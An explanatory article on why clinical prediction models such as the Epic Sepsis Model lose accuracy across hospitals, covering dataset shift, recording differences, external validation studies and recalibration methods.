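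Machine learning researchers call a change in p(x) covariate shift and a change in p(y | x) concept shift. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute concept shift between cancer centres to differences in standards of care and in the frequency of unrecorded factors, such as genetic changes in the tumour. Unrecorded factors can cause concept shift even when biology and treatment are the same. If a dangerous mutation is more common at one centre and nobody records it, patients with identical records will have different average risks at the two centres. A model built entirely on physiological measurements can go wrong in this way.

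### When hospitals measure differently

The fifth row has the same patients, treatment and outcomes as the home hospital, but staff record the sign in only half of those who have it. The AUROC falls to 0.63, as it did when treatment changed. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in when and what staff record as a separate kind of change. Such a change makes the case mix and the relation between predictors and outcome look different in the model's data, although neither has changed.

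*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares intensive care models from hospitals in Dresden and Boston. The models learned much the same relation between heart rate and death, with the lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats per minute, and similar relations for carbon dioxide in the blood. But they learned opposite relations for the share of oxygen in the air that patients breathed. More oxygen went with a higher risk of death in Dresden, as one would expect because sicker patients need more, but with a lower risk in Boston. The likely reason is that Dresden recorded room air as 21% oxygen for patients who were not on a ventilator, while Boston recorded these patients differently.

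The recorded value of some predictors depends on who asks the patient. Van Calster and colleagues mention a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted.

More careful measurement can even make predictions worse. Suppose developers had trained the invented model at a hospital where staff miss half of the signs. It would predict a 16% risk for patients with no recorded sign. At a hospital where staff record every sign, patients with no recorded sign have a true risk of 10%, so the model would overestimate their risk.

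Recorded outcomes also vary between hospitals, which may look for a condition more or less thoroughly or define it differently. In the last row of the table, staff record only half of the outcomes, so the model seems to predict twice as many as occur. When seven expert radiologists examined the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* reviewed models that predict whether knee replacement patients will be discharged somewhere other than home. Some models counted hospice care or retirement communities as "nonhome" and others didn't.

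### How models learn hospital practice

A patient's record also contains traces of what clinicians were thinking. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested how well these traces predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with survival. They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either was predictive.

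The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows why. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at that hour. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Similarly, the survival rate was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after an earlier test, lower than for patients with an abnormal count after a gap of a year or more.

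Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, with one laboratory test at a time plus age, sex and race, so the advantage of including test timing might shrink in a model with many predictors. They also warn that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. If a hospital starts its routine blood tests at 4 am, a test at that hour doesn't suggest that staff are worried about the patient. A model that had learned to treat 4 am tests as a warning sign would overestimate the risk of most patients on the ward.

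The amount of data in a patient's record also reflects how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had classed as severely ill had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore trains the model on patients who are sicker, on average, than those the hospital treats.

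Imaging models can pick up the same kind of information. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Most of the model's apparent skill came from the circumstances in which the hospital took the X-ray.

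Developers need not always discard information about when and how often staff take measurements, because it can improve predictions at the hospital where a model was trained. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models with and without this information on 7,762 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. Including it raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 on later patients from the same hospital, but did not improve it on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals (0.819 without it and 0.818 with it). Trends in the measurements themselves, such as falling blood pressure, improved predictions in both groups.

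Pike then trained models on the many hospitals instead. Now the timing features did help, both at hospitals left out of the training and at the Boston hospital, even when the training sample was cut to 7,762 patients. Training on many different routines apparently helped the models learn what timing means in general, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. This favours pooled models, because a local model can use its own hospital's habits as long as they last but cannot learn which of them are peculiar to that hospital.

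### Why one external test proves little

A test at one outside hospital covers one case mix and one set of habits at one time, so Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever simply "validated". Their best example is a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected in a new cohort, was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an expected range of 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

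*Pitfalls of single-study external validation* (2024) simulates testing a model on only one outside dataset. The model predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, and the data cover 11,931 patients from 14 studies. The researchers used internal-external cross-validation, holding out one study at a time rather than one hospital. Across the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and the calibration intercept from −1.40 to 0.75. With only one study to test on, they could have judged the model worthless or excellent, depending on the study. These were trials and registries from four continents and three decades, so hospitals in one country today would probably differ less.

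Small samples make it hard to tell whether a model really performs differently at a new hospital. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, a model had an AUROC of 0.73 at the hospital that developed it and 0.65 at a second one, which had only 127 patients, 29 of whom had the outcome. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 runs from about 0.53 to 0.77, so the model may have done as well as it did at the first hospital or hardly better than chance. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. They also criticise declaring a model validated whenever the new confidence interval includes the original AUROC. The heart failure model would pass that test because the small sample made its interval so wide.

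In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured how much performance varies between American hospitals, using intensive care records from 2014 and 2015. They trained a separate model of death in hospital at each of the ten largest hospitals in the database, with the same 14 predictors and 1,631 stays each, and tested every model at the other nine. Half of the AUROCs fell between 0.78 and 0.83. The calibration slopes were more troubling. Their median was 0.85 and half fell between 0.73 and 0.98, so in most tests the predicted risks were too extreme.

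Moving a model to another hospital typically reduced its AUROC only slightly (median change −0.018), and many models did better away than at home. Moving the model from the largest hospital, which had an unusually low death rate, reduced performance much more, by a median of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.31 in calibration slope. The share of deaths that a model failed to flag also typically differed by about nine percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients taken together and all other patients. The group with the higher share varied, and neither AUROC nor calibration slope revealed the difference.

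When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals in each region and moved models between regions, the median calibration slope rose to 0.97. Part of that improvement must come from sample size, since the regional models had 5,000 stays each. At death rates of 4% to 9%, 1,631 stays include only about 65 to 150 deaths, and a model fitted to so few will tend to make extreme predictions wherever it is used. So the poor slopes reflect both differences between hospitals and the fact that one hospital may have too few deaths to fit a reliable model.

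All ten hospitals' data differed significantly from one another, but the size of the difference was only weakly related to the loss in performance. Comparing the datasets would not have predicted the losses, so it can't replace a local test.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

If the test goes badly, the next step depends on the reason. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Attempts to fix it make little difference until investigators notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient.

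Researchers have begun to automate the search for these causes. The basic method changes one part of the joint distribution at a time. Suppose the invented model flags everyone with the sign and misclassifies 16% of patients at home. At a new hospital, 400 of 1,000 patients have the sign but their risk is only 30%, and the model misclassifies 34% of patients. With the new hospital's case mix and the old risks, it would misclassify 22%. So 6 of the 18 extra percentage points come from the case mix and 12 from the changed risk.

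This division depends on which change we make first. If we change the risk first and the case mix second, the intermediate figure is again 22%, but now the risk accounts for 6 points and the case mix for 12. Neither order is wrong; the split differs because each change amplifies the other's effect. Anyone who claims that a certain share of a model's loss is "due to case mix" should therefore explain how they calculated it.

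Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, consider the case mix first, but they also look for groups of patients in whom accuracy has dropped sharply, and then for the few predictors that could explain the drop. They applied their method to a model of unplanned readmission trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which treats many people who can't afford care elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up two-fifths of the new hospital's patients.

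The method identified a single predictor, the number of earlier visits to the emergency department, as the best explanation for both the change in case mix and the change in risk. This suggested that the predictor meant something different at the two hospitals, and the researchers found that the hospitals' data systems did extract these visits differently. After they corrected this, the method no longer found any group in whom the change in case mix had significantly reduced accuracy. Retraining the model on local records might also have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it would not have revealed the difference in how the hospitals counted visits.

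## How much accuracy is lost when one model is used in many hospitals?

The best-documented case of a large loss of accuracy is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems makes both the model and the electronic record software it runs in, so hundreds of American hospitals could adopt the model without building anything. Version 1 used the same formula at every hospital, but hospitals can tune version 2 to their own records. Other models have lost far less accuracy, and a few have lost almost none.

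### One formula for every customer

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, and every customer received the same coefficients. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in tests at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

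The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the fall from about 0.80 to 0.63 may not be due only to moving the model. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the university's health policy institute, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

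*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) includes two other results that suggest the definition of sepsis matters a lot. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Kamran and colleagues used a stricter definition and found 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only the predictions made before treatment began. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

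The timing problem also showed up in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) followed 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were 41.5% and 31.4%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had started.

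Ostermayer and colleagues think the racial make-up of their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black, probably contributed to the poor results. This is only a guess, because they didn't compare the model's accuracy between groups.

### The spread between hospitals

Michigan and Houston are single health systems, but a 2023 research letter covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network (summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained each hospital's result from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026). The AUROCs ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

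The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. About 12% of encounters involved sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56), compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest (both 0.72). But one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, higher than the 0.60 at a hospital with a rate of 6.5%.

The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, a local model at those hospitals would have the same difficulty, and part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.72 doesn't come from sharing a model.

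### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering over 2.3 million patients. The table compares their results with the figures Epic reported.

| Epic model | Results combined | Lowest and highest AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration Index | 15 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 11 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
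| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index (death within about a year) | 3 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The loss of accuracy varies greatly between models. The Deterioration Index's average AUROC almost exactly matched Epic's figure. A model of death in intensive care, tested in only one study, had an AUROC of 0.89 compared with Epic's 0.90. The AUROCs of the sepsis, end-of-life and missed-appointment models were all more than 0.1 below Epic's figures.

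The pooled average of 0.65 for sepsis may not be typical of the hundreds of hospitals that used the model, because nine of the eleven results come from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan. The eleven don't include Cull and colleagues' result of 0.83. For readmission, Patel and colleagues conclude that the model fell short of Epic's claims, but the evidence is thin. The lowest result, 0.51, comes from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, a group the model wasn't designed for. At three Duke hospitals the model scored 0.72 to 0.76, about as good as Epic claimed or better. It scored 0.69 even in Lucerne, Switzerland, although Shah expected readmission to be one of the outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates.

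Patel and colleagues also report that at least 93% of the variation in each model's results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. This percentage, called I², is a poor guide to how large the variation is. With tens of thousands of patients at each hospital, chance differences are tiny, so even a gap of a few hundredths in AUROC produces an I² near 100%. The Deterioration Index had an I² of 97%, yet eleven of its fifteen results lay between 0.77 and 0.83. A hospital considering one of these models learns more from the lowest and highest results than from I².

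A shared alert threshold can perform worse in a new population than one would expect from the AUROC. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Among older adults living at home in the south-eastern United States, the same threshold had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98%. The Stanford patients were much more likely to die within the year, so far more of them scored above 45.

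### A version that each hospital tunes

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic specified the inputs, model type and settings, and that their health system, Mass General Brigham in Boston, then trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. This is much like the "recipes" that Shah proposed. Other researchers describe the same step as fine-tuning, which would make the result an adapted model.

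*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the tuned model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. To compare the systems fairly, the study used the score threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
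| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 was still running silently at all four systems, so Wong and colleagues could test it on the same patients as version 2. Version 2 did better at every system than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%.

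The range for version 1 may be the best available estimate of how much a fixed sepsis model's accuracy varies between health systems, because the researchers used the same formula, definition of sepsis and method of analysis throughout. The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.19 for version 1 and 0.10 for version 2. The newer model was more consistent, but local tuning didn't make it equally accurate everywhere.

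Wong and colleagues think one reason is that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it. The share of cases that began in the emergency department was 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

The alert thresholds differed even after tuning. Michigan's was 14 and Emory's was 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer sepsis cases if it had used Emory's. At every system, at least 74% of the patients flagged at the 60% threshold did not have sepsis.

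The sensitivity of 60% also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all cases there at the same threshold.

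### What changed besides local training

Hospitals tune version 2 locally, and it is more accurate than version 1, but we can't conclude that the tuning made it more accurate, because Epic also changed the model in other ways. Epic replaced the regression with a more flexible algorithm and responded to criticism of the model's predictors and outcome, including by training version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. Wong and colleagues tested both versions against Sepsis-3, which favors version 2 because Epic built version 1 around another definition.

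The alerts themselves may have inflated version 2's measured accuracy. Clinicians at the four systems saw them during the study and may have responded by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch and version 1 had already been producing alerts.

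The choice of definition can matter as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues ran their tuned model silently on 198,494 encounters and compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis:

- Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained it on, gave an AUROC of 0.89.
- SEP-1, which the American government uses to measure the quality of hospital care, gave 0.94.
- Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track sepsis, gave 0.85.

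The AUROC varied by 0.09 even though the model and the patients were the same each time. That is almost as much as it varied between the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues.

The AUROC also depends on which patients a study includes. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the sick ones, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The study by Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, whereas the 2021 study at Michigan covered hospitalised patients, so it would be misleading to call the difference between 0.63 and 0.92 progress.

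Wong and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of tuning by running version 2 with and without it on the same patients, because all four systems had tuned the model before using it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, have since tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations and emergency visits at three Boston-area hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system. They had no tuned version for comparison, but the untuned model's AUROC was 0.86, higher than the tuned model's at Michigan or in Oregon.

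This suggests that much of the improvement over version 1 came from the new design rather than from local data, but it is far from proof. Sepsis may be easier to predict in Tufts patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved the model there. A fair test has to use the same algorithm for the local and shared models, as some comparisons do.

Tuttle and colleagues also found a much lower AUROC for the same model, 0.62 on average, when they tested at each hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The 0.86 comes from giving each patient a single score, the highest one in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The hourly test is closer to how nurses use the scores, because the software produces a new one every 15 minutes and a nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing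 how the stay will end. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the hourly test produced about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when each patient counted once.

By contrast, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for their tuned model when they evaluated individual predictions over the next eight hours. This is weaker evidence for tuning than it appears, because the two studies' calculations differ. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stay and then averaged the results. Dutta and colleagues seem to have pooled predictions from all times, which raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores in the first hours after arrival, when most sepsis begins. The studies also measured organ damage differently.

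These results don't measure whether the alerts help patients, which Futoma and colleagues consider the most important question. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital system introduced alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because staff who look harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Still, a poor AUROC doesn't rule out some benefit. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2.

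### Hearts and minds

Sepsis may be an unusually hard case because doctors disagree about what it is and when it starts. There is more evidence on models for heart disease. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,382 models and found that 58% had never been tested externally. The rest had been tested externally 2,030 times in total.

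Wessler and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing, which is its AUROC minus 0.5. The median loss was 11%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.77. The middle half of the results ranged from a 32% loss to a 3% gain. The loss was about 4% in populations closely related to the original patients and 17% in distantly related ones.

The Epic Sepsis Model lost about half of its advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) when its AUROC fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.65. In the study of 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the loss was almost as large, partly because the new patients were more similar to one another.

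In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve. Their models predicted well within the trial that supplied the training data but did no better than chance in the others. Training on several trials together didn't improve predictions for the one left out.

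This result is a serious warning for anyone who has tested a model in only one setting, but it doesn't show that hospitals should train their own. The study used data from trials rather than routine hospital care, and it didn't show that a model trained in one trial would work on later patients from the same clinics. Response to a psychiatric drug is also very hard to predict, so the models may have learned few real patterns that could apply to another trial.

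### A sepsis model that worked in another state

Duke University used one hospital's records from 2014 and 2015 to develop Sepsis Watch, a neural network that follows a patient's measurements over time. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC at the four emergency departments ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives Duke's figures as 0.882 in internal validation and 0.943 on later patients, so the model seems to have lost no accuracy at Summa.

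This is an impressive result for a model from a single academic hospital, tested five years later in another state during a pandemic. It also counts against the idea that a sepsis model must be local to be accurate. But the test was easier than the Epic model's test at Michigan in several ways. Valan and colleagues studied only the first 36 hours after arrival in an emergency department, where sepsis is easiest to predict, and they included patients who went home. They also used Duke's existing definition of sepsis, so the model was predicting the same outcome at the new hospital. The test also wasn't independent, because several of the researchers worked at Duke.

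The definition of sepsis overlaps with the model's inputs. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if staff order a blood culture and the record shows at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate, and a sign of organ damage, such as high creatinine. The model also receives vital signs and laboratory results, so in many cases it may be recognising patients who already meet most of the criteria. This overlap should exist in both Ohio and North Carolina.

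Valan and colleagues report "little variation" between the four departments, which is true of the AUROC but less true of the alerts. When they chose thresholds so that 20% of alerts at each site were correct, the model detected 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at a free-standing one, even though the free-standing department had the highest AUROC (0.960). Sepsis was probably rarer there, so the hospital would have to accept more false alarms to detect the same share of cases.

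### Single-hospital models at 32 other hospitals

The most striking recent success comes from *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 53,452 heavy smokers in a lung cancer screening trial at 33 American hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers trained a model to predict death from cardiovascular disease, using only that hospital's participants, and tested it at the other 32.

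Ordinary logistic regression had an average AUROC of only 0.656 at the other hospitals. Lai and colleagues then restricted the coefficients using published medical research. For example, if earlier studies had established how much a risk factor raises the odds of cardiovascular death, the model had to use that value. These restrictions raised the average AUROC to 0.725. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell between 0.80 and 1.25 for 28 of the 33 restricted models, compared with 8 of the unrestricted ones. The restricted models ranked patients at other hospitals as accurately as unrestricted models trained on combined data from 32 hospitals.

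However, each hospital's data shaped only a small part of its model. Of the 13 coefficients, nine came from published studies, and the other four had to stay within published ranges. The local data mainly set the general level of risk and made small adjustments to those four. The models that worked at the other 32 hospitals therefore consisted mostly of knowledge from large studies done elsewhere.

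The unrestricted models probably performed poorly because they had learned chance patterns from too few deaths. None of the 33 hospitals had enough data to meet a standard minimum for building such a model without the restrictions, while 12 did with them. The unrestricted models would probably have failed with later patients at their own hospitals too, so their poor performance doesn't show that the hospitals were very different.

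### Shared protocols or stable predictors?

All 33 hospitals in the screening trial recruited people under the same rules and recorded information for the same study, which removes many of the differences in measurement that can make a model less accurate in ordinary care. Heavy smokers who volunteer for a trial in different cities are probably also more alike than emergency patients at different hospitals.

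A shared protocol can't be the whole explanation, because the models also worked in a different study. Lai and colleagues applied the coefficients from the screening trial to a separate group of American adults from four racial and ethnic groups, adjusting only for how common the outcome was. Their model ranked patients better than any other model they transferred between the two studies. The antipsychotic trials also suggest that a protocol isn't enough, since trials measure patients carefully and by written rules, yet predictions from one trial didn't work in another.

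The choice of predictors seems to matter more. Smoking history, high blood pressure and calcium in the coronary arteries develop over years and raise the risk of heart disease in most places. Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotic orders, which reflect what a doctor thought that day. Lai and colleagues excluded anything that happened after the scan. They also restricted their model so that it would not learn that a risk factor was protective when confounding made it look that way. For instance, high cholesterol can appear harmless in hospital data because patients who have it are more likely to take statins.

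Sepsis Watch fits this explanation only partly. Most of its inputs are measurements of the body, but others are medicines that staff have given, which carry some of the same information about clinicians' judgement as the Epic model's inputs. Its success may be due more to the emergency setting and the fixed definition of sepsis. To find out, researchers would have to run both models on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis. Valan and colleagues didn't have access to Epic's model, and say that a comparison would have required further contracts and possibly extra costs.

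## Can a shared model be repaired by recalibrating it?

A hospital that finds a shared model inaccurate can correct its predictions for local patients instead of training a new model. This is a strong reply to the case for local training, because models often rank patients about as well in a new place as they did where they were developed, but predict risks that are too high or too low.

Mosfeldt, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality*, report a typical case. Their model of death after a hip fracture, trained on 1,186 Danish patients, predicted an average one-year risk of 38% for 5,055 patients in Stockholm, but only 27% died. Recalibration lowered the average prediction to 24%, slightly below the actual rate, and the AUROC stayed at 0.77.

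### Four ways to update a model

Let p be the risk that the shared model predicts, and let logit p be the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In a logistic regression, logit p is simply the weighted score z. A hospital can change more or less of the model:

1. It can change the intercept, so that logit p_new = a + logit p. This corrects risks that are too high or too low for everyone.
2. It can change the intercept and the slope, so that logit p_new = a + b logit p. This also corrects risks that are too extreme or too moderate.
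3. It can re-estimate some of the coefficients, if a few predictors matter more or less than they did elsewhere.
4. It can re-estimate all of them.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applies three of these to a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby over several cycles of IVF. The table shows some of the results. (ICSI is a form of treatment in which staff inject a single sperm into the egg.)

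| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All re-estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle rather than first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| ICSI rather than ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

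The new intercept is almost the same as the old one, so the original model's average prediction was about right. The second method multiplies every coefficient by about 0.74, because the predictions were too extreme. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains that this method assumes the predictors keep their importance relative to one another. That assumption didn't hold here. The original model gave couples having ICSI 24% higher odds of a baby, but that advantage had vanished in the new data, and only the last method could detect the change.

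### How much local data each one needs

Correcting the intercept takes the least data, because the hospital is estimating a single average. If 100 of 1,000 local patients have the outcome, the true frequency probably lies between 8% and 12%. If 10 of 100 have it, the range is about 5% to 18%, and a correction based on so few patients could make the predictions worse.

Estimating the slope takes more patients than estimating the intercept, because the slope depends on how the outcome differs between patients with low and high predicted risks. Re-estimating every coefficient takes about as much data as training a new model. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept and refitting the whole model only if the local sample is relatively large. They also cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for drawing a precise calibration curve. Many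 hospitals would need years to collect data on that many patients.

*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) tested the trade-off on simulated patients. In one scenario, the outside population differed from the local one in case mix, how common the outcome was, and how strongly one predictor affected it. The local sample was just large enough to meet a standard minimum for training a new model. The table shows the calibration slope, ideally 1, across 200 runs.

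| Method | Median calibration slope | Middle 95% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside model, new intercept | 0.75 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Outside model, new intercept and slope | 1.00 | 0.74–1.29 |
| Local model | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |

Changing only the intercept left predictions consistently miscalibrated. Changing the slope as well made them well calibrated on average, but predictions at any one hospital might still have been clearly too extreme or too moderate. The local model had the worst slope and the lowest AUROC, although it was the only one of the three that data from outside patients couldn't distort.

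The advantage of outside data shrank as the samples grew. When the two populations were identical, using outside data raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 in the smallest samples and by less than 0.01 in samples four times as large.

Results from real patients were similar. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, updated a model that predicts death within five years of a COPD diagnosis. With 10,907 recent English patients, recalibrated models and a newly trained one performed about equally well. With 235 patients from the North East, of whom about 59 died, the newly trained model had an AUROC of 0.727 and a calibration slope of 0.29, so its predictions were far too extreme. Without updating, the shared model had an AUROC of 0.786 and a slope of 1.01. Recalibrating it for these patients was unnecessary but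 did no visible harm.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

If the shared model gives patient A a higher risk than patient B, A also has the higher logit. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number b and adding the same number a keeps A ahead. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, for example, risks of 80% and 50% become 58% and 38%. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of patients does.

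If the slope b were negative, the order of every pair of patients would reverse, and an AUROC of 0.70 would become 0.30. A negative slope in local data means the model ranks patients worse than chance. The hospital should then look for a mistake, such as a reversed code, before it adjusts anything.

The first two methods therefore can't repair a model that ranks patients poorly. Recalibrating the Epic Sepsis Model would not have raised its AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. To change the ranking, a hospital has to re-estimate individual coefficients or add predictors.

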